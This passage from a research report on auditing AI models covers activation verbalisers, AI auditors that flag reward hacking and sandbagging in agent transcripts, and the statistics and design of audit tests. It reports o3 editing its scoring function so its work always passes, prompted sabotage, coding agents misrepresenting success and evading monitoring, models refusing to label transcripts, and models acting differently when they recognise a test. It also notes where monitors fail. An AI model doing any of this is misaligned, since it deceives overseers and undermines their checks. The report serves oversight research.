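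They then tried to improve the verbaliser. One version read 28 layers instead of one. Another also received a weighted average of the activations at all earlier tokens, with weights learned during training, and this helped mainly with identifying a book's period. The combined system, which also had a short final phase of fact-checking, beat the ordinary verbaliser on most tests, but did not do noticeably better on the hint test or on bloggers' ages.

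A separate version of the verbaliser, meant for long transcripts, was trained partly on averages of 4 to 256 neighbouring activations. It recovered secret words and inserted concepts from wide averages better than a verbaliser without this training, and the two performed about equally well on single activations. An auditor could use this version to scan a long transcript with less compute, then read the suspicious parts token by token.

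Reconstruction is a bad way to choose between designs because a verbaliser could earn most of a good score by copying the transcript, which the auditor already has. In one attempt, a verbaliser received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. The system explained about 80% of the variance, but a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64%. The 12-token version did no worse on most of the audit tests, so the researchers don't consider this a major problem yet.

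Longer training can also make the descriptions worse. Averaged over 12 training runs, every score rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 steps, but the descriptions then became less informative about mathematical techniques and a book's period. The missing information might not be in the activations, might not help reconstruction, or might need more training to appear. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so Bazzani and Mossing recommend testing verbalisers on a wide range of tasks.

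### AI auditors on labelled transcripts

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. They used MALT, METR's (2025) collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, which includes examples of *reward hacking* (cheating to get a high score) and *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). METR found real examples of reward hacking by searching for odd scores and suspicious keywords, then reviewing each by hand. It found no severe natural cases of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model edit those instructions out of the written reasoning.

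Hall and Thompson reran METR's test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the benign transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have changed this, but they kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. A refusal is easy to notice in an experiment, but an automated pipeline that treats every unflagged transcript as clean would pass transcripts that the model never labeled.

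METR's earlier results suggest that the sandbagging figure depends heavily on the reasoning the target writes down. Access to that reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code. Auditors would probably catch less sandbagging by a model that wrote out less of its reasoning. Internal evidence might help in that case, although this test didn't include any.

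Even the measured rates look worse when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will flag 80 of the 100 bad transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. The chance that a flagged transcript is really bad is

$$\frac{80}{80+495}\approx 14\%$$

People would review 575 transcripts instead of 10,000, but they would never see the 20 bad ones among the rest. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of the alarms to be true.

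METR warns that the frequency of bad behaviour in MALT isn't a base rate, because METR selected many of the transcripts for being suspicious. Zhang (2026) gives a better idea from real use in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in about the same share. At a base rate of 2%, the same detection rates would produce 160 true alarms and 490 false ones, so about a quarter of the alarms would be true.

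Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but aren't yet suitable when it is important to catch nearly every case. The arithmetic supports this if the error rates are well known. In the first example, the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts, and the true rate can be recovered as

$$\frac{5.75\%-5\%}{80\%-5\%}=1\%$$

But if the false-alarm rate on these transcripts were 4% instead of 5%, the same 575 flags would imply that 2.3% of the transcripts were bad. When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can more than double the estimate.

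### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester plants 30 findings and all 30 reach the auditor. An assistant that misses 10% of findings would still achieve this with probability $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. In general, if none of $n$ findings goes missing, the highest miss rate that the result can't exclude with 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the assistant reports all 30 findings in a test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its omission rate is 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 findings with no omissions, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. If the assistant omits one of the 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

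These figures assume that each finding is a separate trial. If the tester reached 30 by planting each of three findings in ten similar reports, and the assistant treats every copy of a finding alike, there are only three trials. A clean result would then exclude only miss rates above 63%, which is much weaker evidence than 30 varied findings would give.

Tests for slant and shared identity need larger samples because they compare two rates. If an assistant misses 20% of findings under one condition and 10% under another, a tester needs about 200 findings per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

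### When the test is easier than the audit

A tester can usually state a planted finding in a sentence, but a real one may be a weak pattern across hundreds of readouts that nobody has thought to describe. METR has the same concern about its prompted examples of sandbagging, which it says are often obvious. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the share of known errors the best AI checkers found in policy research papers rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months, but the 99% applies to papers with a single known error. An auditor doesn't know how many findings there are or what kind to expect. Testers can make the test more realistic by planting findings of varying difficulty and by reusing real ones from past audits, such as the readouts that treated English speakers as Russian.

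The scoring can also be wrong. Looking for one named finding is easier for a model judge than looking for anything missing, but testers should still compare its verdicts with human ones. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, the original keyword-based scorer disagreed with human labels in 62.5% of a new set of cases, while the model that replaced it agreed with them in 96.9%.

Expert answers can also be an unreliable standard. Haklay and colleagues checked a component that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token, and found that it gave that token the most attention in only 42% of examples. A test based on the published description could therefore mark an agent wrong for correctly disagreeing with it, or mark an agent right for having memorised it. Using invented findings avoids both problems.

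An assistant might also take more care than usual if it recognises a test, and audits are often easy to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) compared automated audit transcripts with transcripts of real use. On average, the audit transcripts were judged more realistic in only 4.6% of comparisons, rising to 32.8% when the auditing agent had real system prompts, tools and code to work with. A planted readout could stand out in the same way if a person wrote it. Testers could instead take the readout from a genuine description of another model, then check whether a separate model can pick it out.

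The hardest limitation to overcome is the lack of ground truth about what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing a deception detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently lack them. *DECODE* (2026) describes a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, where different language models often give the same component contradictory labels. Planting the readout "the model suspected a test" can show whether that message reaches the auditor, but not whether a genuine readout with the same words is true.

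### Building an interface that can be tested

Most of these tests are impossible if the interface produces only a finished report. The most useful addition is a link from every claim to the raw readouts behind it, with the layer, the token and the surrounding transcript. Zhang's report similarly links its example findings to full session transcripts. With such links, a tester can remove only the evidence a claim cites, rerun the assistant and see whether it still makes the claim.

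The assistant should also quote its evidence. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), a model that answers questions about a text must quote one sentence from it or say that it contains no answer. Ordinary software can then check that the sentence appears in the text. This rules out invented quotations, but a real quotation may still not support the claim. In another prompt from the same work, a checker is given the agent's full record and told to look for errors, omissions and understated problems. This might catch many of the errors, but Fox and colleagues' results suggest that a general question about omissions will miss most omissions. Giving the checker a list of specific findings to look for should work better.

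Links can't show what a report leaves out, so the interface also needs to record every search, including how many readouts it covered and which ones the assistant opened. It should save the activations, prompts and exact model versions. Without these, nobody can repeat the audit with reworded questions or a different assistant.

All this takes up storage and makes reports more cumbersome, and many auditors will never open the links. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, most participants never opened a source. But software can follow every link, so the links would still allow routine testing, and people could focus on the few claims that would change their verdict.
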